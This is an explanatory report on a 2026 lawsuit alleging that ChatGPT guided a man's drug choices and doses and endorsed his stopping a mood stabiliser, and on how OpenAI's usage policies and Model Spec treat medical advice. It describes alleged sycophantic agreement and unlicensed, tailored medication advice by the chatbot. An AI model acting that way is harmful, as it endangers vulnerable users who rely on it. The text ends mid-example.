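# OpenAI's medical-advice policies and safeguards, and the Rosenthal lawsuit of October 2026

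## The Rosenthal complaint and the background to it

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old San Francisco resident, sued OpenAI in October 2026 over medical advice he says he got from ChatGPT. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and supported his decision to stop a drug his doctor had prescribed. He says his mental health got worse and that he spent weeks in hospital in 2025. Rosenthal argues that the advice broke California law because ChatGPT has no medical licence. No court has ruled on his claims.

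OpenAI has written rules that cover nearly every step of that story. Its published usage policies, which set out what people and businesses may use its products for, restrict medical advice. Its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, covers how ChatGPT should answer medical questions. The company also tests its models' health answers and has built protections for users in a crisis. Rosenthal's suit raises the question of how much these measures help a person who is unwell and asks ChatGPT what to do about his medication.

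OpenAI has estimated that 40 million users ask ChatGPT healthcare-related questions every day, according to Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death*. The category is broad, covering everything from what a blood test measures to whether to stop taking a prescription.

### What Rosenthal alleges

Rosenthal, who had a history of attention deficit and depression, began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poems, according to Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), a Turkish news report on the suit. His exchanges with the chatbot grew more intense over time, and he says he became dependent on it. He came to consult it about which drugs to take, how much to take, and what to do about the treatment his doctor had prescribed.

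He alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop taking a mood stabiliser. Doctors prescribe mood stabilisers, of which lithium is the best known, to prevent extreme mood swings. His condition deteriorated and he spent weeks in hospital.

The original English-language report is CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. Turktime, a second Turkish outlet, credits CBS for its report, *ChatGPT'nin tavsiyeleri hastanelik etti*, in which Rosenthal again says that ChatGPT helped him pick drugs, guided him on doses and supported his decision not to follow the prescribed treatment. TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* summarises the case in the same way. The reports' agreement is weak evidence that the events happened, since every version goes back to what Rosenthal and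 his lawyers have alleged.

Rosenthal complains of several failures that call for different remedies. Wrong information about a drug interaction is a factual error, whoever asks. Help with choosing a drug and a dose is a recommendation, which could do harm even if every fact in it were correct, because ChatGPT cannot examine a patient or order a blood test. Support for stopping the mood stabiliser may have contained no medical claim. In both Turkish accounts, Rosenthal makes the decision and ChatGPT agrees. If that is what happened, the failure looks like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users instead of correcting them. A model could do this even if it scored very well on a test of medical knowledge.

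Rosenthal's alleged dependence on ChatGPT will probably also matter to the argument over cause. Turktime reports his claim that the conversations contributed to his decline, which is weaker than claiming they were the only cause. OpenAI could reply that he made the decision himself and might have made it without a chatbot. Rosenthal could answer that agreement from something he had come to rely on carried more weight than agreement from a stranger would have. Neither position can be judged without the conversations, and neither Samanyolu Haber nor Turktime quotes any messages from them. Neither outlet reports what ChatGPT told Rosenthal about his condition, or whether it offered him a diagnosis.

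### The claims, the court and the dates

The complaint appears to make two legal arguments. The first is that ChatGPT gave medical advice without a licence or professional competence, in breach of California law. The second, according to Samanyolu Haber, is that OpenAI built ChatGPT to increase engagement more than to keep users safe, which Rosenthal's lawyers say is a particular danger to mental health. The licensing argument depends on the content of the replies Rosenthal received, while the design argument depends on choices OpenAI made for all its users and what the company knew when it made them.

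Samanyolu Haber places the filing in San Francisco but does not name the court, and the city has both a state superior court and a federal district court. Which court it is matters because many of the state-court suits over ChatGPT are now before one judge in a coordinated proceeding. The Turkish reports name only OpenAI as a defendant. They do not identify Rosenthal's lawyers, list the formal claims, or say what money or court orders he is seeking. They also do not give the exact filing date, but it was no later than 18 October 2026, when Samanyolu Haber published its report. Both outlets mention a hospital but do not specify that it was psychiatric.

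Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June 2025 and spent weeks in hospital before the end of the year, so the conversations that could have led to his admission took place between June and December. OpenAI revised its usage policies that October. Which version applied therefore depends on when he was admitted, and neither report gives the month. ChatGPT Health, the part of ChatGPT meant for health conversations, is not relevant here because OpenAI did not announce it until January 2026.

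Neither report names the model Rosenthal used. GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the other suits against OpenAI, was ChatGPT's default in June 2025, and GPT-5 replaced it in August. GPT-4o is a reasonable guess for Rosenthal's first weeks, but paying users could choose among several models, and the conversations about medication may have come months after the ones about poetry.

All of these allegations come from a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. The plaintiff's lawyers write it and choose what to quote and what to leave out, and they do not have to prove anything in it at that stage. The defendant answers later, and can also ask the judge to dismiss the case early. In deciding that request, the judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so a decision to let Rosenthal's suit proceed would not mean that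 the court had found his allegations true. He would still have to prove them with evidence such as the full chat logs, his medical records and OpenAI's internal documents.

### Information and tailored advice

Much depends on the difference between general health information and tailored advice. OpenAI's usage policies use the term "tailored advice" for advice fitted to one person's circumstances. In the lithium example, it is general information that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in the blood. Anyone may print that, and it is true regardless of who reads it. Telling a particular man that he can safely take ibuprofen tonight, on his present dose and with his other prescriptions, is tailored advice. Most of the pharmacology is the same, but someone has applied it to a patient and reached a conclusion about what he should do.

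Doctors need a licence for that second step because it depends on details about the patient, such as kidney function, past episodes, or a drug they forgot to mention. A leaflet leaves that step to the reader and their doctor, but a chatbot can take it in the same reply as the general fact, often without the reader noticing.

The line between information and advice is hard to apply to a long conversation. A user might spend weeks telling a chatbot about his diagnosis, his prescriptions and his wish to stop taking them, then ask in general terms whether people do well after coming off mood stabilisers. A general answer might pass as information if read on its own, but to this user, at this point, it works as advice. Conversely, a reply that only tells him to ring his doctor before changing anything addresses his own case but is hardly the practice of medicine.

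Most of what Rosenthal describes falls on the advice side. Choosing a drug and dose for someone is highly tailored advice, as is endorsing his decision to stop taking a drug. The alleged errors about drug interactions could fall on either side, depending on how he asked and what information ChatGPT already had about his prescriptions.

Other plaintiffs have raised the same issue. CBS News (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man* that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in July 2026, arguing that ChatGPT had crossed from providing information into practising medicine without a licence. California's attorney general said in a January 2025 advisory, quoted by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), that only human professionals can be licensed to practise medicine in the state. Under that position ChatGPT could not have obtained a licence, so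 the dispute in California is mainly over whether its replies amounted to practising medicine.

### Rules for users, instructions to models, safeguards in products

OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not for tailored medical advice can mean three different things, which public argument about the company tends to conflate.

OpenAI may be stating a rule for users, as it does in its usage policies. These set out what people may do with the product, and a person who breaks them can lose access. Such a rule doesn't stop ChatGPT from answering. A user who has never read the policies can ask about his dose and get a number, though formally he is the one who has broken the rule.

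It may be describing an instruction to the model, as in the Model Spec. The company sets out how ChatGPT should respond to the question, then trains the model towards that behaviour. Training makes some replies more likely and others less so, but it does not reliably produce the intended answer. A model that handles a question well with no prior conversation may handle it badly after weeks of intimate conversation. An instruction may also not cover the case at hand, or may conflict with another, such as an instruction to respect the user's choices.

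Or it may be referring to a safeguard built into the product, which operates whether or not the model's reply is good. A separate program might scan the conversation for signs of a crisis and put a helpline number on the screen, or pass the conversation to a more cautious model. Safeguards fail too, by missing a case or by triggering so often that people learn to ignore them. But one can at least ask whether a safeguard was switched on at the time and whether it triggered.

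If Rosenthal wrote in 2025 that he meant to stop taking his mood stabiliser, the user rule would have had no effect at that moment. The instruction would have shaped the reply to some degree. A safeguard would have helped only if OpenAI had built it to treat stopping a prescribed drug as a warning sign, and a message about stopping a drug need not contain any words that suggest suicide or self-harm.

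OpenAI can cite a rule for users as a warning that the customer ignored, but a plaintiff can cite the same rule to show that the company foresaw the danger. The National Law Review reports that the insurer Nippon Life has done this in a suit over legal advice from ChatGPT. Nippon Life argues that a change to the usage policies proves OpenAI recognised the risk and responded with a "behavioral patch" when it should have built safeguards into the system. The argument applies to medical advice with little change, and it fits the claim by Rosenthal's lawyers that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety. Neither Samanyolu Haber nor Turktime reports whether the lawyers make this argument.

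## OpenAI's usage policy on tailored medical advice

OpenAI has restricted medical advice in its usage policies since at least February 2023 and has reworded the restriction several times. The current version dates from 20 November 2026, but most of the public argument concerns the wording of 29 October 2025, which many users took to be a ban on medical questions. The versions differ on whether someone in Rosenthal's position breaks the rules by asking ChatGPT about his own medication.

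### How the wording changed

The 15 February version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited customers from using its models to tell people whether they had a health condition, or to give instructions on how to treat one. OpenAI allowed tailored legal or financial advice if a qualified person reviewed it, but the health rule had no such exception and covered treatment instructions whether or not they were tailored. The same page also required consumer products in medicine to carry a disclaimer about the use of AI and its limits, so OpenAI evidently expected some medical products to exist.

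In January 2024 OpenAI split its usage policies into three lists: universal prohibitions, rules for people building on its models, and rules for the GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT called GPTs (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). OpenAI barred GPTs "performing regulated activities" from the store. That ban would presumably have covered a GPT presented as a psychiatrist, although Bai doesn't give medicine as an example.

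The next revision, of 29 January 2025, was in force when Rosenthal began using ChatGPT. According to CTV News, users were not to "perform or facilitate" activities that could significantly affect the "safety, wellbeing, or rights of others", such as "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice". Medical advice was now treated the same way as legal and financial advice, and the word "tailored" left room for general health information, which the 2023 wording had arguably prohibited.

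CTV News does not say which of OpenAI's policy lists the clause came from. The phrase "of others" suggests someone advising another person, so the clause would fit best among the rules for developers. OpenAI's changelog for that date shows it still had a separate set of "Universal Policies". If the clause was in the developers' list, it was probably never aimed at ordinary ChatGPT users.

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the separate lists with one set of rules for all its products. *Usage policies* (2025) gives legal and medical advice as examples of what it forbids, which is the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional has "appropriate involvement". OpenAI dropped financial advice from the examples, changed "medical/health" to "medical", and made the need for a licence the test of which advice the clause covered. It also removed the link to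 the safety of others. The earlier clause had seemed to be about advising other people, but the new one applied to everyone and didn't specify who was receiving the advice.

OpenAI also changed the preamble. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the company had previously said customers should have "flexibility to use our services as you see fit", whereas its new aim was to set "a reasonable bar for acceptable use".

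OpenAI published this text at least 26 days before it took effect. A printout of the page from OpenAI's website, dated 3 October 2025, shows the effective date of 29 October at the top and a changelog entry for that date. A second printout of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), from 7 November, has the same medical clause. Between the two printouts, OpenAI corrected the preamble, which had mistakenly promised to hold people accountable for "appropriate use" of its services.

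*OpenAI Restricts Use of ChatGPT for Medical Advice*, by the health-law firm Hooper Lundy, dates the announcement to 29 October and notes that seven lawsuits, including wrongful-death claims, followed in California within days. The early printout shows that the text was public by 3 October, so OpenAI is unlikely to have written it in response to those lawsuits, though it could have anticipated litigation.

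OpenAI published its latest revision on 21 October 2026, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported. The previous version stayed in effect until 20 November, according to the notice in OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) bars customers from "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" that requires a licence, again unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. OpenAI dropped the mention of legal and medical advice, though medicine is still a field that requires a licence. It also added a ban on stating or implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

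OpenAI did not publicise the change to the advice clause. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on model training, children and teenagers, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to its models, but does not mention medical advice or licences. The new sentence on credentials closely resembles a California statute, Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026. As Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains, that law forbids AI developers from using terms that falsely suggest a medical licence. OpenAI has not given the statute as its reason. The new text also appeared after news of Rosenthal's suit, but no source connects the two, and a rewrite covering so many subjects was probably under way before he sued.

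The operative words of each version are set out below.

| Version | Operative words | Who gives the advice, on the plainest reading | Quoted from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2023 | "providing instructions on how to cure or treat a health condition" | Anyone using the models to instruct someone | OpenAI |
| 10 January 2024 | "performing regulated activities" | The publisher of a GPT in the store | Bai |
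| 29 January 2025 | "providing tailored legal, medical/health, or financial advice" | A person whose activity affects others | CTV News |
| 29 October 2025 | "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" | Unclear | OpenAI |
| 20 November 2026 | "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" | The maker or seller of a tool | OpenAI |

### What the clause covers

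The clause on tailored medical advice is in a list that OpenAI introduces with "you cannot use our services for". "You" means the customer, who may be an individual, a hospital or a software company. The policies are conditions OpenAI sets for its customers, so they do not bind OpenAI itself. ChatGPT is not a party to them either and cannot break them.

The word "provision" in the October 2025 text is ambiguous. People normally provide advice to somebody else, so a user asking about himself would be receiving it. But one could also say that he is using the service for the provision of advice to himself. The other items on the list don't settle the matter, because some, such as harassment, involve another person, while others, such as real-money gambling, can be done alone.

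Commentators disagreed about what the clause meant. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* read it as a warning against using ChatGPT's answers on other people, and expected it to affect mainly users who present themselves as lawyers or doctors. Muldowney and Bender (2025), in *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, read it as telling users not to seek such advice from ChatGPT at all. The 2026 wording is much closer to the Tom's Guide reading. OpenAI has not said whether it always meant this or narrowed the rule.

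OpenAI does not define "tailored" in the policies. A recommendation based on a user's diagnosis, current dose and side effects clearly qualifies. A reply giving the usual dose range of a drug the user has named is much harder to classify, because it answers the user's question but would be the same for anyone who asked.

The words "requires a license" are also hard to apply, because licensing rules apply to people, state law decides when they need a licence, and OpenAI does not say which state's or country's law it means. A friend who says "I'd cut down if I were you" about a drug has given tailored advice, and whether he needed a licence depends on how the local statute defines medical practice. Courts have had trouble with the same question about legal advice. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) cites a 2014 decision in which South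 Carolina's Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, an online document service, was not practising law when it helped customers complete forms from the information they entered. So a document fitted to one customer did not count as legal advice, at least for those forms in that state.

The sensible reading of the clause is that it covers advice for which a human would need a licence. Otherwise, someone might argue that only a human can practise medicine, so nothing a chatbot writes ever "requires a license" and the clause covers nothing.

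"Appropriate involvement" is looser than the 2023 condition for legal and financial advice, which required a qualified person to review the information. A psychiatrist might be involved by reading each reply before the patient does, checking a sample every month, or approving an app's design without ever seeing a conversation. OpenAI does not specify which of these would be enough, or whether a nurse or pharmacist could take the place of a doctor.

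OpenAI's *Service terms* for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for health organisations, come closest to setting a standard for appropriate involvement. Users of that product must verify its output and exercise "independent professional judgment" about the patient, without relying "primarily or solely on the output". By that standard, a doctor who approved replies without reading them would not be appropriately involved. However, the terms do not apply to consumer ChatGPT, so they show only what OpenAI asks of clinicians who use the healthcare product.

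### A question about a dose

Suppose a man who takes a mood stabiliser tells ChatGPT his diagnosis, dose and side effects, and asks whether he should take less. With no doctor involved, ChatGPT replies that a lower dose sounds reasonable and suggests one.

Under the current policy, the man has broken no rule on professional advice, because he has not built a tool or offered one to anybody. ChatGPT's reply doesn't break the policies either, because they bind customers, though it may well go against OpenAI's instructions to the model. Although OpenAI wrote the rule for its customers, the wording describes OpenAI itself better than anyone else in the example. OpenAI built an AI tool and offers it to the public, and the tool has just provided tailored advice without a licensed professional.

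The man very probably would not have broken the January 2025 rules either, since he put only himself at risk. The October 2025 text is harder to apply. If "provision" means giving advice to someone else, he did not break the rule. If it also covers obtaining advice for oneself, he did, but only once ChatGPT answered. If ChatGPT had declined to suggest a dose and told him to ring his psychiatrist, it would have given no tailored advice, and he would have complied. This stricter reading makes a customer's compliance depend on how OpenAI's own model responds, which is an odd way for a rule to work and a reason to prefer the other reading.

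If the man's sister instead asks on his behalf and passes the reply on, she has arguably provided him with tailored advice under the October 2025 wording, but she hasn't under the 2026 wording, because she did not build or offer a tool. A developer who sells a "medication coach" running on OpenAI's models almost certainly falls under the 2026 clause and would need to involve a licensed professional.

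The man's psychiatrist might also have told him a month earlier that they could try a lower dose. She is involved in his treatment, but she never saw the reply or agreed to the number in it, so only a very loose reading of "appropriate involvement" would cover this case.

A separate rule would matter if the patient also let an AI agent change his pharmacy order. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes medical actions "without human review", and in 2026 it specified that these include transactions and submissions that materially affect a person's safety. The rule doesn't require the human reviewer to be licensed, and it is not clear whether the patient could review the change himself.

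### The supposed ban of November 2025

Around the start of November 2025, users on X began quoting the October clause as proof that ChatGPT would no longer answer medical or legal questions. The Decoder article *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* found the same rumour on LinkedIn. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ChatGPT's usage terms now forbid it from giving legal and medical advice*, read the clause as a restriction on ChatGPT itself and mentioned user reports of refusals. Bloomberg Law noted that some lawyers had celebrated prematurely, wrongly believing that the clause banned legal advice.

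Karan Singhal, OpenAI's head of health AI, replied on X on 3 November. "Not true," he wrote, adding that this was "not a new change to our terms" and that "Model behavior remains unchanged." He said ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would continue to help people understand legal and health information. OpenAI gave CTV News almost the same statement.

Singhal was right that there was no ban. Bloomberg Law reported two weeks later that ChatGPT still produced legal advice, including draft contracts, when asked. Baker Donelson told its clients they could keep asking for medical, legal and financial advice. The reports of refusals are weak evidence against him, because a model can refuse a question one day and answer it the next under the same policy. Nobody appears to have compared answers to the same questions before and after 29 October.

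However, OpenAI had recently changed how ChatGPT handled conversations with people in distress, an update Tom's Guide described as separate from the dispute over medical advice. Some users who found ChatGPT more cautious that week may have noticed a real change and wrongly attributed it to the policy revision. Singhal's statement is best read as referring to that revision, not to everything OpenAI did to the model that autumn.

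His claim that the terms had not changed is only partly right. The January text already restricted tailored medical advice. The Decoder states that earlier versions also had a line about advice that "requires a license". That is true of the substance, but the January passage that CTV News quotes does not contain those words. If the January rule was for developers, the October revision also extended it, at least on paper, to tens of millions of people asking about their own health. Users who noticed that the clause now seemed to apply to them had read it with some care, but they wrongly assumed that a rule for customers would change the model's answers.

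### Enforcement

OpenAI's penalties for violating its usage policies have changed little. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it might ask a customer to change a product, and that it could suspend or terminate the account for repeated or serious violations. For GPTs, Bai lists warnings, limits on sharing and exclusion from the GPT Store. Under the present policies, a customer may lose access or face other penalties, and can appeal.

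OpenAI has published much less about how it finds violations. According to its November 2022 changelog, developers no longer had to register their applications because the company would rely on "a combination of automated and manual methods" to detect breaches. That change came a few months before OpenAI wrote the 2023 health rule, and the company has since depended on catching problems after a product is in use. The 2026 revision brought back prior approval for services that let others use OpenAI's models directly, but it does not require approval merely because an app has a model built into its own features. The maker of the medication coach could therefore launch it without OpenAI reviewing it first, unless something else about the product required approval.

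The policy pages give no figures for enforcement of the advice clause. Neither Bloomberg Law nor Tom's Guide describes a user who lost an account for asking a medical question, and there are probably few. Tom's Guide notes that OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 as a source of help with health queries, so banning people for asking would have meant removing a large share of its customers for using the product as it had encouraged them to. Enforcement against businesses that sell medical advice is more plausible, because there are fewer of them and OpenAI can cut off their access to the model, but no such case has come to light either.

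### Safety rule or liability shield

Some lawyers treat the October 2025 clause mainly as a safety measure. The law firm Hooper Lundy links it to the concern that users may mistake ChatGPT's output for a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. *ChatGPT Restrictions Explained* (2025), by the law firm KJK, welcomes the clause for making clear that ChatGPT can help people understand ideas but cannot replace a licensed professional. OpenAI's placement of the clause under the heading "Protect people" supports this view.

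Others think its main purpose is to protect OpenAI. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Law that the company meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as it could. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel called it "just a shift in liability" and doubted it would be enough. Baker Donelson and FindLaw also see an attempt to limit legal exposure. Muldowney and Bender object on moral grounds. They agree that nobody should use a chatbot for medical advice, but argue that responsibility lies with companies that design products to imitate medical language and profit when people rely on them. OpenAI did not answer Bloomberg Law's question about its intent.

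For individual users, the evidence better fits the view that the policy was meant to limit OpenAI's liability than the view that it was meant to improve safety. A safety rule has to change what somebody does, but OpenAI said the model would behave as before, and there is no sign that the company acted against users who asked for tailored medical advice. Most of them had presumably never read the policy. The case for a safety purpose is much stronger for developers, because a company building a health app has a reason to read the terms and could hire a clinician to comply with them.

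In its 2026 revision, OpenAI limited the clause to people who build or offer tools, giving up most of whatever protection the clause had provided against individual users. Roberts had suggested that the company might countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, on the ground that the user had broken the terms. That would now be very difficult under this clause if the user had asked only about himself. A company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to make this change. OpenAI can still rely on other terms. In the Winters case, it has pointed to a statement in its terms of service that people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*.

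It is doubtful that the October clause would protect OpenAI well against Rosenthal's lawsuit. Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that the clause makes malpractice suits harder because a malpractice claim requires some kind of agreement to give advice, but he was discussing legal malpractice. Rosenthal's claims, as reported, rest on licensing law and the product's design, and the lack of an agreement to treat him would not obviously defeat either kind of claim.

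Plaintiffs can also use the policy against OpenAI, as Nippon Life has tried to do. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) reports that the insurer sued in federal court in Illinois, alleging, among other things, the unlicensed practice of law. According to Intelligibberish's *Insurance Company Sues OpenAI After ChatGPT Convinced Woman to Fire Her Lawyer* (2026), Nippon Life presents the October 2025 revision as the point at which OpenAI explicitly prohibited reliance on ChatGPT for legal advice. This implies that no such restriction existed before, but OpenAI had restricted tailored legal advice in February 2023 and again in January 2025. The older texts may be more useful to a plaintiff, because they suggest that OpenAI had recognised the danger of unreviewed professional advice, including medical advice, more than two years before Rosenthal asked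 ChatGPT about his drugs.

OpenAI would face a further problem if it relied on the October clause against a user. To show that the user broke it, the company would have to say that ChatGPT gave him tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, which is very close to what Rosenthal is trying to prove. If OpenAI said instead that ChatGPT gave him only general information, he would not have broken the clause.

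## What OpenAI's Model Spec tells ChatGPT to do with medical questions

OpenAI's usage policies bind its customers, while its instructions to ChatGPT are in the Model Spec. Under the 2025 versions, ChatGPT should give people medical information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals. OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026, and it is unconfirmed whether that rule remains unchanged.

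### How the Spec works

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Most of the Spec is instructions to the model, many with examples of good and bad replies. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was training its models to follow these principles, but warned that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document. The overview doesn't describe the training method. Cornelißen's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes the same warning from the October 2026 version.

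OpenAI also wants each model to follow the version of the Spec it was trained on, not later ones. Rosenthal used ChatGPT from June 2025, and a rule that OpenAI published in October 2025 would not by itself have changed how an older model answered him. However, OpenAI can retrain a model after release, so knowing which model he used might not be enough to tell which version applied.

Under the Model Spec, every instruction has a level of authority, and when two instructions conflict, the one with the higher level prevails. The October 2025 version has five levels, shown here with an example of each.

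| Level | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Do not encourage self-harm, delusions or mania |
| System | OpenAI | Comply with applicable laws |
| Developer | OpenAI or a developer | Provide information without giving regulated advice |
| User | OpenAI, a developer or the user | Support users in mental health discussions |
| Guideline | Any of them, even by implication | Avoid swearing |

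A developer is a person or company building on OpenAI's models. Developers' instructions have developer-level authority and users' instructions have user-level authority, so a developer's instruction overrides a user's request. ChatGPT's own earlier messages have no authority. If it told a man on Monday that stopping his medication sounded sensible, that reply should not influence its answer on Friday. In practice, a model's earlier replies do influence its later ones, because they are part of the text it is responding to.

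### The rule on regulated advice

On medical, legal and financial matters, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to "equip the user with information without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional would be better placed to give. ChatGPT should also add a short disclaimer, a recommendation to see a professional, or both.

In the medical example, a user says he gets dizzy and can't see when he stands up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. In the approved reply, ChatGPT explains that this is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It lists common causes, including certain medications, suggests standing up slowly, and describes when to see a doctor. The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation is a single sentence telling the user that he has orthostatic hypotension.

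Both replies name the same condition, and the good one is fairly confident about it. OpenAI objects to a flat diagnosis with no mention of other causes or of when the symptom might be serious. It doesn't object to ChatGPT discussing the user's own symptom.

Refusing to help also violates the Model Spec. In the section's other example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares, and OpenAI rejects a reply that only says ChatGPT is not a licensed adviser and cannot answer. The section has no other examples, and neither of these two involves a prescription. Dizziness on standing is an easy case because general information is useful to nearly everyone who asks. With a psychiatric drug, acting on the same general fact could be safe for one patient and dangerous for another.

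Because the rule is at developer level, a developer can switch it off with an explicit instruction, but a user cannot do so by saying they accept the risk. For example, a company making software for hospital pharmacists could tell the model to recommend doses outright, and the model should comply unless a higher rule forbids it.

It is less clear whether people who publish custom GPTs in ChatGPT can lift the rule. OpenAI counts them as developers, which suggests that they can. But the company has also promised that "customization" and "personalization" in its consumer products will never override anything above guideline level. If a custom GPT counts as customization, its publisher could not make it act as a prescribing psychiatrist.

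A separate section on mental health has the rule that fits psychiatric medication most closely. It is stricter than the rule on regulated advice, and tells ChatGPT to avoid "providing diagnoses, or recommending specific treatments or medication". But it has less authority, because it is a user-level default that the user can override with a plain request. A man who writes that he wants no sympathy, only the name of the best antidepressant for him, has arguably done that. The rule on regulated advice would still stop ChatGPT from deciding for him, but ChatGPT could compare several drugs and describe who each tends to suit.

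In this section, OpenAI also rejects replies that only refer the user elsewhere. One reply it marks as a violation opens by telling a suicidal user "I am not a therapist" and then gives a helpline number.

Some questions about doses also fall under a root-level rule against advice that could cause immediate physical harm if it were wrong. Questions about lithium doses probably do, because the toxic level in the blood is not far above the effective level. In those cases ChatGPT should acknowledge its lack of expertise, suggest precautions and keep to generic advice. Elsewhere, OpenAI gives "providing incorrect medication dosages" as an example of an execution error, meaning a mistake by a model that has understood its task, which shows that the company had considered wrong doses by October 2025.

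### What changed during 2025

The version of 12 February 2025 treated medical questions in much the same way. The writer Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists regulated advice at developer level and mental health at user level, as in October. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the section on limits as a complete list of reasons to refuse a request, and stressed people's freedom to explore ideas. OpenAI was trying to reduce unnecessary refusals, which helps to explain why the medical answer it approved is so forthcoming.

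In February, OpenAI (2025) wrote that some harmful requests called for "refusal or extra caution". By October, it had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", where safe completion means giving as much help as the model safely can.

The larger change, which OpenAI had made by 27 October, extended the rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. According to Mowshowitz, the February version of the rule mentioned neither. Under the new passage, ChatGPT should acknowledge what a person is feeling without affirming "ungrounded" beliefs that might lead to distress, and should try to recognise signs of delusion or mania.

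In OpenAI's example of mania, a user feels incredible after two nights without sleep, believes he is getting closer to universal truths, and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. ChatGPT should point out that he has slept very little and may be deciding on impulse, then encourage him to talk to a mental health professional or someone he trusts. Cheerfully looking up flights violates the Model Spec, even though the flight itself is harmless. The same reasoning applies to a request to stop a mood stabiliser, where stopping also removes a drug meant to prevent such episodes.

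In the October 2025 text, OpenAI also compares ChatGPT to a conscientious employee, who should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant". ChatGPT "may politely push back" when a request seems to go against the user's interests, while respecting his final decision. This instruction is weak for a case like the one Rosenthal alleges, because "may" permits disagreement without requiring it, and a model could easily slide from respecting a decision into endorsing it. Under the mental health section, ChatGPT can also reinforce the user's positive behaviour, and a model might well mistake a patient's wish to take charge of his own treatment for behaviour to praise.

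Rosenthal also says he became dependent on ChatGPT. A root-level section of the October 2025 Model Spec forbids any relationship that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human contact, and says ChatGPT should help people handle their lives without making their decisions for them. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the year's last revision, which added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Those principles do not apply to Rosenthal, who is 39.

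### The reorganisation of October 2026

OpenAI rebuilt the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The company dropped most of its detailed style rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it also began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

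In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command, which ranks instructions, "fundamentally unchanged". Users can still override user-level rules. He judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

That and OpenAI's description of the retired material as style guidance both make it likely that the rule on regulated advice survived in some form. But the description is not fully reliable. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI also removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which he says were never matters of style. A rule about disclaimers could more plausibly be classed as style than one about loving humanity.

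If the old rule has gone, ChatGPT would have to rely on the five values instead. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care includes following "relevant social and professional norms", while harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Together these could lead to the same answer about dizziness. They are harder to apply to a prescription, because it isn't obvious which profession's norms are relevant. A psychiatrist would normally want to assess a patient, which ChatGPT cannot do, before changing his drug. A pharmacist might explain how doctors usually reduce the dose and then send him back to his doctor.

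OpenAI also expanded its guidance on people who may be about to make a mistake. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns equally against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants. GPT should consider how the user might react to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think again. It can raise these points, but the decision remains the user's.

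This addresses sycophancy better than permission to push back politely, because it gives the model something specific to do. But OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. Anger will probably fade by morning, whereas a manic episode can last for weeks and impair the judgement the user is supposed to exercise. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. The angry email has that weakness for questions about psychiatric medication.

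### A question about stopping lithium

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has taken lithium for bipolar disorder for two years and now feels better than he has in a long time. He is sleeping three hours a night without feeling tired. His next appointment is a month away, and he asks whether he can just stop taking the tablets.

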